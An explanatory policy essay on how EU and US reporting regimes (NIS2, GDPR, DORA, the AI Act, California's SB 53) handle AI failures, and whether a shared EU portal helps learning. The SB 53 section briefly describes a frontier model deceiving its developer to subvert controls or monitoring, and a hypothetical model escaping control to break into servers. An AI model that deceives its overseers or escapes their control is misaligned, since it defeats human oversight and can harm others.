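# Shared incident reporting across regulators and what it teaches about AI failures

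## Why one AI failure may be reported several times, and what learning from it means

Incident reporting means notifying an authority, or adding a record to a shared database, when something goes wrong. Aviation, healthcare and finance have done it for decades. Many laws now require organisations to report cyberattacks, leaks of personal data and, more recently, failures of artificial intelligence (AI). Each such law or scheme, called a reporting regime, sets out which incidents must be reported, to which authority, by when and with what content. The regimes developed separately, so one failure can fall under several of them. The European Union and the United States are therefore working on shared intake, in which a single report can serve several regimes or authorities.

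Suppose a bank uses an AI agent (a program built on a language model that can take actions by itself) to handle fraud alerts. The agent can read customer records, write to customers and freeze accounts. After a software update, it starts attaching other customers' records to its letters, and over one weekend it freezes several hundred accounts whose owners have done nothing unusual.

At least four kinds of authority will want to hear about this. The national cybersecurity team needs to know whether an attacker was behind the leak and whether other organisations run the same software, because it may have to warn them the same day. The data protection authority will ask how many people's records leaked, what the records contained and what the bank is doing for those people. The financial supervisor will care as much about the frozen accounts as the leak, since customers cannot pay their rent,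 and will also ask which outside supplier the bank depended on. An AI authority, if AI law covers the agent, will ask which version of the system was running, what it did and what the staff overseeing it could see. All four could get full answers to their questions and still miss that one update caused both the leak and the freezes.

Seven reporting regimes matter most for AI failures in the EU and the US. The law firm Taylor Wessing compares the European cybersecurity and data rules, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the AI laws.

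- NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive: operators of important services report significant incidents to national authorities or response teams, so that the services keep running.
- GDPR, the EU's data protection law: organisations report breaches of personal data to data protection authorities, for the sake of the people concerned.
- DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act: banks and other financial firms report major IT incidents to their supervisors, who look after the stability of the financial system.
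- The Cyber Resilience Act: manufacturers of products with digital elements report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting. This duty has applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page.
- The EU AI Act: providers of high-risk AI systems, and of the general-purpose models that pose the widest risks, report serious incidents, meaning AI incidents or malfunctions that lead to one of the harms on the Act's list.
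- CIRCIA, the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022: companies in sectors such as energy, finance and health will report cyber incidents to the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.
- SB 53, a California law: developers of the most advanced ("frontier") AI models report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

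Some of these duties are not yet in force. CIRCIA's final rule was still waiting for White House review in November 2026, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The AI Act's obligations for one large group of high-risk systems start only in December 2027, under a provisional deal described in Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The bank in the example could therefore have to file reports on the leaked records today but none on the agent as an AI system.

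The duties also fall on different companies. The bank holds the customer data, a vendor may have built the agent, and a third firm may have trained the model inside it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the signs of an AI incident are often scattered across cloud providers, downstream developers and partner companies, so no single organisation sees all of them.

### What a report is for

Reports serve emergency response, accountability and learning, and a report that suits one of these purposes often suits the others badly.

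Emergency responders need a report early, when the least is known. A few lines are enough if they reach someone who can act. In Europe that is often a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which helps victims of cyberattacks. The *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), by France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, argues that reporting belongs together with the help these teams give, and that victims report to people they already trust. *Analysis of health care professionals' incident reports on medical devices in Croatia*, a study of faulty medical devices, similarly says that a report needs to contain only enough to trigger an investigation, which then supplies the details.

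Accountability calls for a different document, because an official who may fine the bank wants a complete and settled account of who knew what, who approved the update and whether the bank followed its own rules. Such an account takes weeks to prepare, and the bank's lawyers will read every line before the bank submits it. People write differently when they expect this kind of reader. The review *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes focus groups that Archer and colleagues ran with 52 staff at one mental and community health trust in the English National Health Service (NHS). Staff found the aims of incident reporting unclear, and many believed its main role was to assign blame.

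A report meant for learning is best written for an engineer or analyst, who may work at another company and may read it years later. That reader wants full detail, including the text of the update, the agent's logs, the warning that a clerk dismissed on Saturday morning, and the explanations that investigators tried and dropped. Much of this is useless in an emergency and awkward in an enforcement case. It also takes the longest to assemble, because investigators usually find the causes of a failure well after it has stopped.

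Lawmakers have dealt with part of the conflict by asking for reports in stages. NIS2 requires an early warning, then a fuller notification, then a final report. The European Commission's draft template for AI incidents is also staged. Sidhu and colleagues note that it contains only brief questions about the likely cause at the start and leaves root causes to the final report. Staging solves the problem of time and most of the problem of length. It does little about the problem of who reads the report, since the authority that receives the candid final version may have the power to punish.

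For AI, people have not agreed on what reports should do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) says reporting should make those affected aware of risks, give developers an incentive to manage risk better, and give regulators a clearer view. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists continuous learning as a goal, along with closing the information gap between government and industry and coordinating the response to known problems. Sidhu and colleagues attribute the differences between existing AI report forms to this lack of consensus. A form meant to support an analysis of causes has to be longer than one meant to flag cases for investigation.

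### Near misses and two kinds of analysis

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. If a clerk had noticed the agent's odd letters and switched it off before they went out, the bank would have had a near miss. Near misses are valuable because they expose the same weaknesses as accidents without the harm, but they can easily go unreported. *Fix and forget or fix and report*, a study of hospital staff, gives the example of a practitioner who is about to administer a drug and sees that the dose is far too high. She can simply correct the dose, or correct it and also file a report. If she only corrects it, the patient is just as safe, but the hospital never finds out that its system let the wrong dose through. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is based mainly on harm that has happened and leaves out near misses.

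Causal analysis reconstructs which technical, human and organisational factors produced a single incident. For the bank, that would mean tracing the update from the engineer who wrote it, through the tests it passed, to the permissions that let the agent freeze accounts without anyone checking. Aggregate analysis looks for patterns and trends across many records, for example whether agents with permission to act alone are involved in harmful incidents more often than agents that must ask first.

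Causal analysis and aggregate analysis need different things from a report. Causal analysis works best with details specific to one case, many of them in free text. Aggregate analysis needs records that describe similar things in similar terms, which pushes designers towards tick-boxes and fixed categories. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether any set of categories can cover every AI incident without overlap and still be detailed enough to be informative.

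### Four tests of learning

Whether a reporting system supports learning depends on the answers to four questions, not just on whether it collects reports. A system can do well on one question and fail another.

It is hard to tell from a count of reports alone whether more of the relevant failures are being recorded. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns that raw counts cannot show whether AI systems have become more harmful or merely more common. A rise may also mean that reporting has improved. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* found significantly higher reporting rates in English hospital trusts that encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told staff what came of them. Those higher rates are no sign that patients there were in more danger. Automated monitoring alone will not capture all the failures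 that go unreported. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

Reconstructing the cause of an AI failure depends on whether someone kept the logs and settings and passed on enough of them. This is still difficult in cybersecurity, despite decades of practice. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, studied 8,257 incidents from 2025 and could identify how the attackers got in for only 5% of the intrusions (Muncaster, 2026, *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident Response*).

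The English hospital study concludes that accurate measurement requires standard definitions and a minimum set of data in every record. AI incident records do not yet meet these requirements, which makes them hard to compare. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, hosts several classification schemes, some sorting incidents by cause and others by harm. Its editors have not applied any single scheme to the whole collection.

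People who report incidents tend to lose faith that fixes will follow. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* collected 65 comments from healthcare staff about what went wrong after they filed a report. The most common complaint, with 19 comments, was that reports rarely led to concrete change. Another 12 comments were about hearing nothing back.

### Three views of shared intake

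Claims about how shared intake would do on these tests are still largely predictions, because CIRCIA's mandate is not in force and the EU's plan is under negotiation. The Commission proposed a single-entry point, one EU portal that ENISA would run. Governments in the Council want national entry points instead, as The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Most of the evidence on all sides therefore comes from older systems in other fields.

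Supporters expect shared intake to end the fragmentation and to free staff from paperwork for more useful work. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a presentation to member states, cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had to notify more than one authority of a cyber incident, and 21% had to notify five. The Commission argues that this duplication may discourage reporting, draws staff away from dealing with the incident and leaves authorities with data that they cannot compare. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), a statement from the technology industry, calls for a portal that also covers the AI Act, and for one harmonised template with the same fields and definitions for several regimes. In the US, Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reports a similar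 promise of harmonised reporting from Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, links fragmentation to learning, explaining that no agency ever has the full picture when incidents go to different agencies on different terms.

The burden is real, but the figures for it are weak evidence about learning. The same briefing repeats a claim that some companies spend up to half of their staff's time on cybersecurity compliance. That figure is the top of a range and covers all cybersecurity rules, not just incident reporting. The Commission's estimate of €41.5 million in yearly savings assumes that the portal would halve reporting costs. Neither figure shows that companies would use the time saved to find out why their systems fail.

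Critics worry that a form shared by several regimes would collect what they all need and lose what only one of them needs, unless a field is added for it. Any version of the bank's report would include the date of the incident, the number of customers affected and a contact person, but it might omit the wording of the update and the list of actions that the agent could take without approval, which an analyst of AI failures would want first. The worry has some basis, since one aim stated in the Commission's presentation is to minimise the number of fields that companies complete. The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about sectors: a fault in a ship's navigation system has little in common with an incident on a financial market, and one definition may fit both poorly.

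This objection applies more to the shared template than to the shared channel. A portal could accept four complete forms as easily as one short one, and Taylor Wessing reads the EU proposal as mainly aligning the channel, with some information requirements staying specific to each regime. Shared forms don't have to lose detail either. CISA added detail to its own form in November 2026, using a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, though such a catalogue is little help when an agent goes wrong with no attacker involved. Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* notes that the EU proposal does not yet include AI incident reporting. That protects AI reports from a common form but keeps them separate from the cybersecurity and data protection reports on the same event.

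A third group thinks that both sides pay too much attention to the form. In their view, learning depends on candour and on having people who can analyse the reports. Candour is largely a matter of reporting culture, the shared expectations that affect whether people report errors and how openly they describe them. Their best example is the NHS. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* compares its national reporting system, which had gathered over 4 million reports since 2003, with the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which had about 1.25 million after starting in 1976. Despite the NHS system's volume of reports, long-term studies offered little evidence that care had become safer. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, see a related weakness in AI incident databases, which were modelled on aviation but have no comparable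 system for investigating accidents. The Congressional Research Service warns that giving consolidated duties to an agency as short of resources as CISA has been in 2025 and 2026 could be worse than the present fragmentation.

These positions only partly match support for or opposition to a portal. The six governments that oppose the EU portal still want common definitions and a common set of data to report. CENTR (2026), the association of Europe's national domain registries, also objects to the EU portal but supports national ones. Its complaint, which is close to the third group's, is that the EU design treats a report as a single act of compliance, even though operators and authorities stay in contact throughout an incident.

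The NHS record is weaker evidence than it appears. Reports may have prevented some harm that nobody counted, even though there is no proof that care became safer. Hospital reporting also mostly involves individual staff and their employer, whereas AI reporting regimes involve companies and the state. A nurse may keep quiet because she fears her manager, while a company weighs fines, lawsuits and its share price, and has lawyers to help it decide how much to write down.

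## Which AI failures have to be reported

A company's lawyers decide whether it has to report a failure before they decide how much to write. Shared intake cannot help with failures that no law requires anyone to report. Some AI failures will still be reported to an authority as data breaches or cyberattacks, but the authority may then see only the breach or the attack. Whether it learns about the AI depends largely on what triggers a report under AI law, and those triggers cover less than what people would ordinarily call an AI failure.

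### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an AI incident or malfunction is serious if it results, even indirectly, in at least one of these harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption to the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
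- serious harm to property or to the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) defines failure broadly but harm strictly. A misclassification, a sharp drop in accuracy, a temporary outage or any unexpected behaviour can count as a failure. The failure can cause harm indirectly, as when a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the result and the patient is harmed. The basic test is whether the harm would have happened without the failure.

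A disruption, however, counts only if it is irreversible, for example because it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure or causes a permanent loss of patient data or financial transactions. Property damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The Act does not say that infringements of fundamental rights must be "serious", but the Commission interprets it that way and would require reports only on infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a credit-scoring system that excludes people in certain neighbourhoods.

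The draft also leaves out harm that results from users' own unexpected errors. This makes it harder to learn from incidents, because investigators often need to find out whether an operator simply made a mistake or the design contributed to it. EU medical device law handles this better because its definition of an incident includes use errors caused by a device's ergonomics.

The bank's fraud agent shows how much falls outside the definition. The bank can unfreeze the accounts, so the disruption is not irreversible. The leaked records might qualify, since data protection is a fundamental right, but a few hundred letters may not be "large scale". The reporting duty may not apply to the agent at all, because it covers only high-risk AI systems. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.

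### Who reports, and how fast

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The provider is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it must meet a final deadline even if the cause is still unclear. It may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

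After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it, assess the risk, take corrective action and cooperate with the authorities. It must also tell them before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission would treat software updates, overwritten training data and modified log files as possible alterations of this kind. This rule may be more useful than the report itself for reconstructing a failure.

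A separate duty covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, which other companies build into their products. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in the law firm act legal's summary *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to track and document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and where appropriate to national authorities. The article doesn't set a deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign as one way to show that they comply, sets fixed limits.

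| Event | High-risk AI systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious incident that is also a "widespread infringement" across several EU countries | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | No separate limit | 5 days |
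| Death of a person | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The Code sets a deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, although the statutory definition in Article 3(49) does not mention them. The scope of the duty is already disputed. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July 2026 intrusion at the AI platform Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

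### When another law takes over the report

Paragraphs 9 and 10 of Article 73 cut the duty back where it would overlap with other EU law. They work as follows.

1. The provider checks why its system is high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use, such as credit scoring or recruitment. Others are high-risk because they are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of them.
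2. For an Annex III system, the provider asks whether it is subject to another EU law with equivalent reporting obligations. For a medical device there is no such question, and the limit applies automatically.
3. Where the limit applies, the provider no longer reports deaths, injuries, disrupted infrastructure or damage to property and the environment under the AI Act. It reports only infringements of fundamental rights.
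4. Any other report goes to the other law's authority, on that law's terms.

A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system is the system's provider under the AI Act. A faulty update could make the system write wrong values into the loan records and permanently destroy transaction data. On the Commission's draft reading, this could be an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, which the bank would normally have to report under the AI Act within two days. But banks already report major IT incidents under DORA. If DORA counts as equivalent, as seems likely, the bank would not have to file the AI Act report and would report only to its financial supervisor.

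DORA requires the bank to analyse the root cause, and the bank could truthfully answer that a software update corrupted a database. It would not have to tell anyone which version of the model was running, what data it had used to retrain the model, which tests the model had passed or what the staff overseeing it could see. The bank would not have to report this failure to the AI authority, but it would have to file an AI Act report if the same system refused applicants from certain neighbourhoods, because that is discrimination. If the bank had bought the system from a software company that no equivalent law covers, that company would have to file a full AI Act report on the failure caused by the update.

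Suppose a manufacturer sells software for reading chest scans as a medical device. The software starts missing tumours after a hospital installs a new model of scanner, and a patient dies because her diagnosis comes months late. The manufacturer would normally have to report a death under the AI Act within 10 days, but here it reports under the Medical Device Regulation instead. That law covers every kind of device, including hip implants, and there is no particular reason for a report designed for all of them to cover which scanners the training images came from, whether accuracy differs between scanners or how the software showed its confidence to the radiologist.

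The manufacturer would have to file an AI Act report only if the missed tumours also infringed fundamental rights, for instance because the software failed far more often for patients of one ethnic group. To find that out, it would have to break down the errors by group. An AI-specific report would prompt that analysis, but a manufacturer that hasn't already done it will have no infringement to report. The Commission's draft has a placeholder for an example of the medical device rule, but it contains only an ellipsis.

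The limit on reporting also affects what evidence is kept. Article 73 of the EU AI Act bans altering the system only where that article requires a report. A bank that owes no such report therefore has no duty under Article 73 to preserve the faulty model, and it will want to restore service quickly. (Medical device law has a similar ban of its own.) The Act also requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of every serious incident reported to them, so the Commission does not receive unreported incidents this way.

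The rule sensibly spares manufacturers from describing one death to two authorities in the same fortnight, and device regulators know far more about hospitals than an AI authority does. But the rule removes the questions about AI along with the duplicate report. Lawmakers could add those questions to the single report, which is one of the better arguments for a shared form with fields for specific technologies.

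### What is in force in December 2026

The AI omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), turned the provisional deal on the AI Act into law. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the regulation entered into force on 27 July.

The omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements for those systems, and the main obligations of the companies involved. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

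The omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which belongs to a different chapter and began to apply on 2 August 2026 with most of the rest of the Act. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that this general date did not change. The duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems is therefore formally in force, while the rules that make a system high-risk are not. The most natural reading is that Article 73 does not yet apply to any systems, though the omnibus does not state this explicitly.

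Some high-risk systems will still be exempt after December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council say this exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in early 2027 and doesn't change its design could run it for years without having to file an Article 73 report. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

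The omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, the company will usually report serious incidents to the AI Office rather than to a national authority. The same applies to high-risk systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include regulated products and some systems that financial institutions provide. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), another law firm's summary, advises affected companies to change their notification procedures. Article 73 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the article to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

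The Act required the Commission to issue official guidance by 2 August 2025, but the draft did not come out until 26 September 2025. In the notice that opened the consultation, *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission asked for examples of how Article 73 interacts with other reporting regimes, which suggests that it had not settled the overlap. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's omnibus proposal, available on IPEX, the EU parliaments' document exchange, listed the guidance as still in preparation. As of early December 2026 the Commission appears to have published only the draft, so the 5% threshold for property and the "large scale" test for fundamental rights could both change. DLA Piper (2025) describes broad industry criticism of the statutory definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined.

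For now, the part of the EU regime in force is the duty on general-purpose models, which the omnibus did not postpone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) cites a news report that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how many there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety and security practices. That the Commission had to ask how many there were suggests it did not receive a report on every incident, either because the companies did not report some that they should have or because the definition did not cover them all.

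### Critical safety incidents in California and other states

California's SB 53 covers a much smaller set of companies than Article 73. It applies to developers of frontier models, which the law defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results;
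- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model deceives its own developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such behaviour do not count.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

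The developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law encourages developers to report incidents with less powerful models but does not require it. It also lets members of the public file reports, which Article 73 does not provide for.

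Only SB 53's deception trigger can apply before anyone has suffered harm, so developers don't have to report some incidents that engineers would learn a lot from. If thieves copy the weights of a frontier model and nobody is hurt, SB 53 requires no report, whereas a developer that has signed the EU Code of Practice would probably have five days to report the theft. Similarly, a frontier model that escapes its developer's control and spends a week breaking into other companies' servers doesn't meet the loss-of-control trigger unless someone is injured.

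New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now uses the same definition. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied safety incidents to much higher thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 is also modelled on the Californian law. A shared definition makes it easier for one report to satisfy several states, although in practice developers will have to meet the shortest deadline.

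### The dispute over near misses

Like the AI Act, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an incident as an event that has led to harm. It calls an event that could have led to harm an "AI hazard". Other definitions are wider. The AI Incident Database accepts any alleged "harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. Dixon and Frase (2025) also count near misses as incidents in their proposal for mandatory reporting, written at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

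People who prefer the narrow definition worry about burden and noise. The European Commission argues that without a filter, authorities would receive a flow of reports that they don't need to act on or even know about. Sidhu and colleagues point out that automated monitors already produce so many alerts that checking them takes up a lot of staff time. The volume of reports could be very large, since a company could describe every harmful answer its filters block as a near miss. It is also much harder for a company to tell when someone nearly died than when someone did, and a regulator could not fairly fine a company for failing to report a near miss if nobody can say what counts as one.

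The argument for a broader definition is that authorities need early warning. The Commission's own draft lists an early warning system, meant to help authorities spot dangerous patterns, as the first objective of Article 73. A definition that covers harm only after a death or an irreversible disruption is hard to reconcile with that objective. If severe harms are rare, analysts will also have few records in which to find a pattern. Mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

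EU cybersecurity law requires companies to report some near misses that the AI Act does not. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused or is capable of causing severe operational disruption. An electricity company whose AI system nearly shuts down part of the grid might therefore have to tell the cybersecurity authority but not the AI authority.

The burden argument is convincing against a duty to report every near miss, but much less so against a duty to report a few well-chosen kinds. SB 53 imposes such a duty for models that deceive their developers, and the Code of Practice comes close with its deadline for security breaches. Lawmakers could add other events that a company can recognise without guessing how close it came to disaster, such as an agent acting without permission.

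Even a short list of reportable failures would need a rule for counting them. Sidhu and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a failure that recurs, or that appears in many separate deployments of one model, is one incident or many. The question matters more for near misses than for accidents, because the same fault in a widely used model could come close to causing harm thousands of times before it causes any. Filing one report per fault, with a running count of its occurrences, would keep the number of reports manageable and still let analysts see how common the fault is.

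## How the EU's single-entry point would route a report

The European Commission wants companies to submit mandatory failure reports through a single portal. It proposed the portal in November 2025 as a new Article 23a of NIS2, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Unlike the package's changes to the AI Act, the part that contains the portal is still under negotiation. The Council prefers national portals, but the European Parliament may keep the Commission's version.

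### The path of one report

Suppose the bank with the faulty fraud agent discovers on Monday morning that the agent has leaked customer records and frozen accounts. An employee logs in to the portal. Under Article 23a of NIS2, as the Commission proposes to amend it (Osborne Clarke, 2025), she could prove which company she represents with a European Business Wallet, a digital identity for companies that the Commission has proposed separately. She enters the facts once, and the bank can use that notification to meet its duties under every law whose reports go through the portal. For a bank, these are mainly DORA and GDPR, because DORA replaces NIS2's reporting rules for financial firms.

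The portal then forwards the notification to the authorities named in each law, in this case the financial supervisor and the data protection authority. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, another law firm's summary, describes ENISA as a technical service provider that would also make an initial check of the notification's format. The authorities would keep their present powers. Article 23a requires tools that let them load a report into their own systems.

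First reports usually contain little detail, so Article 23a lets a company retrieve and add to what it has submitted. The bank could send the basic facts on Monday, the number of customers affected on Wednesday and the cause a month later, without starting a new form each time.

The text doesn't settle whether each authority would see the whole report or only the part that concerns it. Authorities must have access to the information as their own laws require, which suggests that each would see only its own part. The data protection authority might then see only the leak and the financial supervisor only the freezes, even though the bank described both in one form. This depends on technical specifications that ENISA would write with the Commission, the network of national CSIRTs and the authorities.

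The portal would also take voluntary reports. Under the amended Article 30 of NIS2, any organisation could use it to report a near miss, even if NIS2 does not otherwise cover them. An AI near miss would qualify only if it endangered data or a computer service, but it would not have to involve an attacker. For example, an organisation could report that an agent almost deleted a hospital's appointment records, but probably not that an agent almost gave a patient dangerous advice.

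### What ENISA could read

An analyst needs access to reports from several regimes to find a pattern across them. ENISA would run the portal, but Article 23a bars it from accessing the notifications unless one of the underlying laws allows it. GDPR does not give ENISA access, but the Cyber Resilience Act does, and a manufacturer's report under that act normally reaches ENISA and the national CSIRT at the same time.

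NIS2 is in between. National authorities tell ENISA about a significant incident where appropriate, particularly if it concerns two or more countries. Every three months, each country also sends ENISA a summary with anonymised and aggregated data on incidents, threats and near misses. These summaries can show that one kind of incident is becoming more common, but not that a leak in one report and a service failure in another had the same cause, because they leave out the details that would connect the two.

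There are good reasons to keep ENISA from reading the reports. Collected reports on serious weaknesses would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, and companies may write less if an agency with no role in their case can read what they submit. But the restriction means the EU could build a portal for all these reports and still have nobody who can study them together.

Article 23a does not require reports that come from the same notification to carry a common reference number. Such a number would help a little, because two authorities that are legally allowed to share information could use it to find each other's files without ENISA having to read them.

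### Six sets of deadlines

Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six regimes that the proposal would affect, two of which have not come up yet. The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive covers disruptions of essential services from any cause, including floods and sabotage. The eIDAS Regulation covers electronic identification and trust services such as electronic signatures.

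| Law | First report | Fuller report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware (24 for trust services) | One month after the fuller report |
| GDPR | 72 hours after becoming aware (proposed: 96) | Details may follow in phases | No fixed deadline |
| DORA | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report | One month after the fuller report |
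| CER Directive | 24 hours after becoming aware | None | One month later, where relevant |
| eIDAS | 24 hours | None | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after becoming aware | One month after the fuller report for severe incidents; 14 days after a fix is available for exploited vulnerabilities |

The portal itself would not change these deadlines. If the bank discovers the leak at nine on Monday morning and classifies it as a major incident at noon, its DORA report is due at four that afternoon. Under the proposed rules, its GDPR report would not be due until Friday morning. The bank could send both on Monday, but it would then be telling the data protection authority about a leak it had barely begun to investigate. DIGITALEUROPE complains that the scattered deadlines already force companies to file premature updates.

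In one case, the proposal would remove the need for a second report. If a manufacturer reports a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act and includes the information NIS2 requires, that report would also count as its NIS2 report.

### Fewer data breaches on record

GDPR currently requires a company to report a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Commission wants to require reports only for breaches likely to result in a high risk, and to extend the deadline to 96 hours. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a June note by the Cypriot Presidency, the Council's earlier drafts combined the high-risk threshold with the old 72-hour limit. The Presidency moved to 96 hours after several delegations asked for a more ambitious text.

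The higher threshold matters far more for learning than the deadline, because breaches below it would no longer appear in the authorities' records. If a shop's chatbot shows one customer another customer's address and last order, the shop may well have to report this today, but it probably would not if only high-risk breaches counted. A single case is hardly worth an official's time. But if two hundred shops use the same model and each has one such case, the model probably has a fault, and the data protection authorities would no longer have the reports that could reveal it.

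GDPR also requires companies to document every breach internally, including its effects and their response. An authority can ask to see that record, but it would first need a reason to ask.

The change is reasonable because it lets officials spend less time on misaddressed emails and more on serious leaks. The Commission also plans a common EU list of high-risk breaches, so that companies in different countries report the same kinds. A yearly count of the smaller breaches, sorted by cause, would preserve much of the pattern with little extra work. Without it, the number of reported breaches will fall sharply when the new rule starts, whether or not companies protect data better.

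### AI Act incidents stay outside

The Commission's proposal left out incidents that companies must report under the AI Act. The portal would be compulsory for reports under NIS2, GDPR, DORA, the CER Directive and eIDAS, according to the Commission's presentation to member states (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025). An AI failure would go through the portal only if one of those laws also covered it. A bank with a faulty credit-scoring system could use the portal for its DORA report, but would have to send any AI Act report by another route.

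DIGITALEUROPE wants the portal to cover the AI Act and to be built on the existing platform for the Cyber Resilience Act. Neither drafting nor cost looks like a serious obstacle to including AI incidents. Article 23a would serve any EU law that provides for reporting through the portal, so a short amendment to the AI Act could add them. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a set of Commission slides from February, puts the cost of adding another law at €500,000, on top of €6 million to build the portal. The stronger reasons to wait are that the reporting duty for high-risk systems has no practical effect yet, the report form is still a draft, and the reports go to market surveillance authorities and the AI Office, which the other regimes do not use.

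The Council of the EU's negotiating mandate of 21 October 2026 does not appear to change this. The Council's announcement, *Digital rulebook* (2026), refers to data, privacy and cyber reporting rules. The Brussels Times describes changes to cybersecurity and data incident reporting and does not mention AI incidents.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft mandate from June, lists the AI Act in its title among the laws to be amended. This is only weak evidence that the single-entry point would cover AI incidents. The amendment could concern something else, and the Presidency's note from the same month covers each of the new reporting articles without mentioning AI incidents. Parliament has not yet adopted a position, so it has not added them either.

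### The platform that already exists

The Commission's text allows ENISA to build the portal on the Cyber Resilience Act's Single Reporting Platform. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), this platform opened on 11 September 2026, the same day manufacturers' duty to report began. Before the launch, ComplexDiscovery noted that ENISA had not yet published the platform's web address, so most manufacturers had little chance to practise using it.

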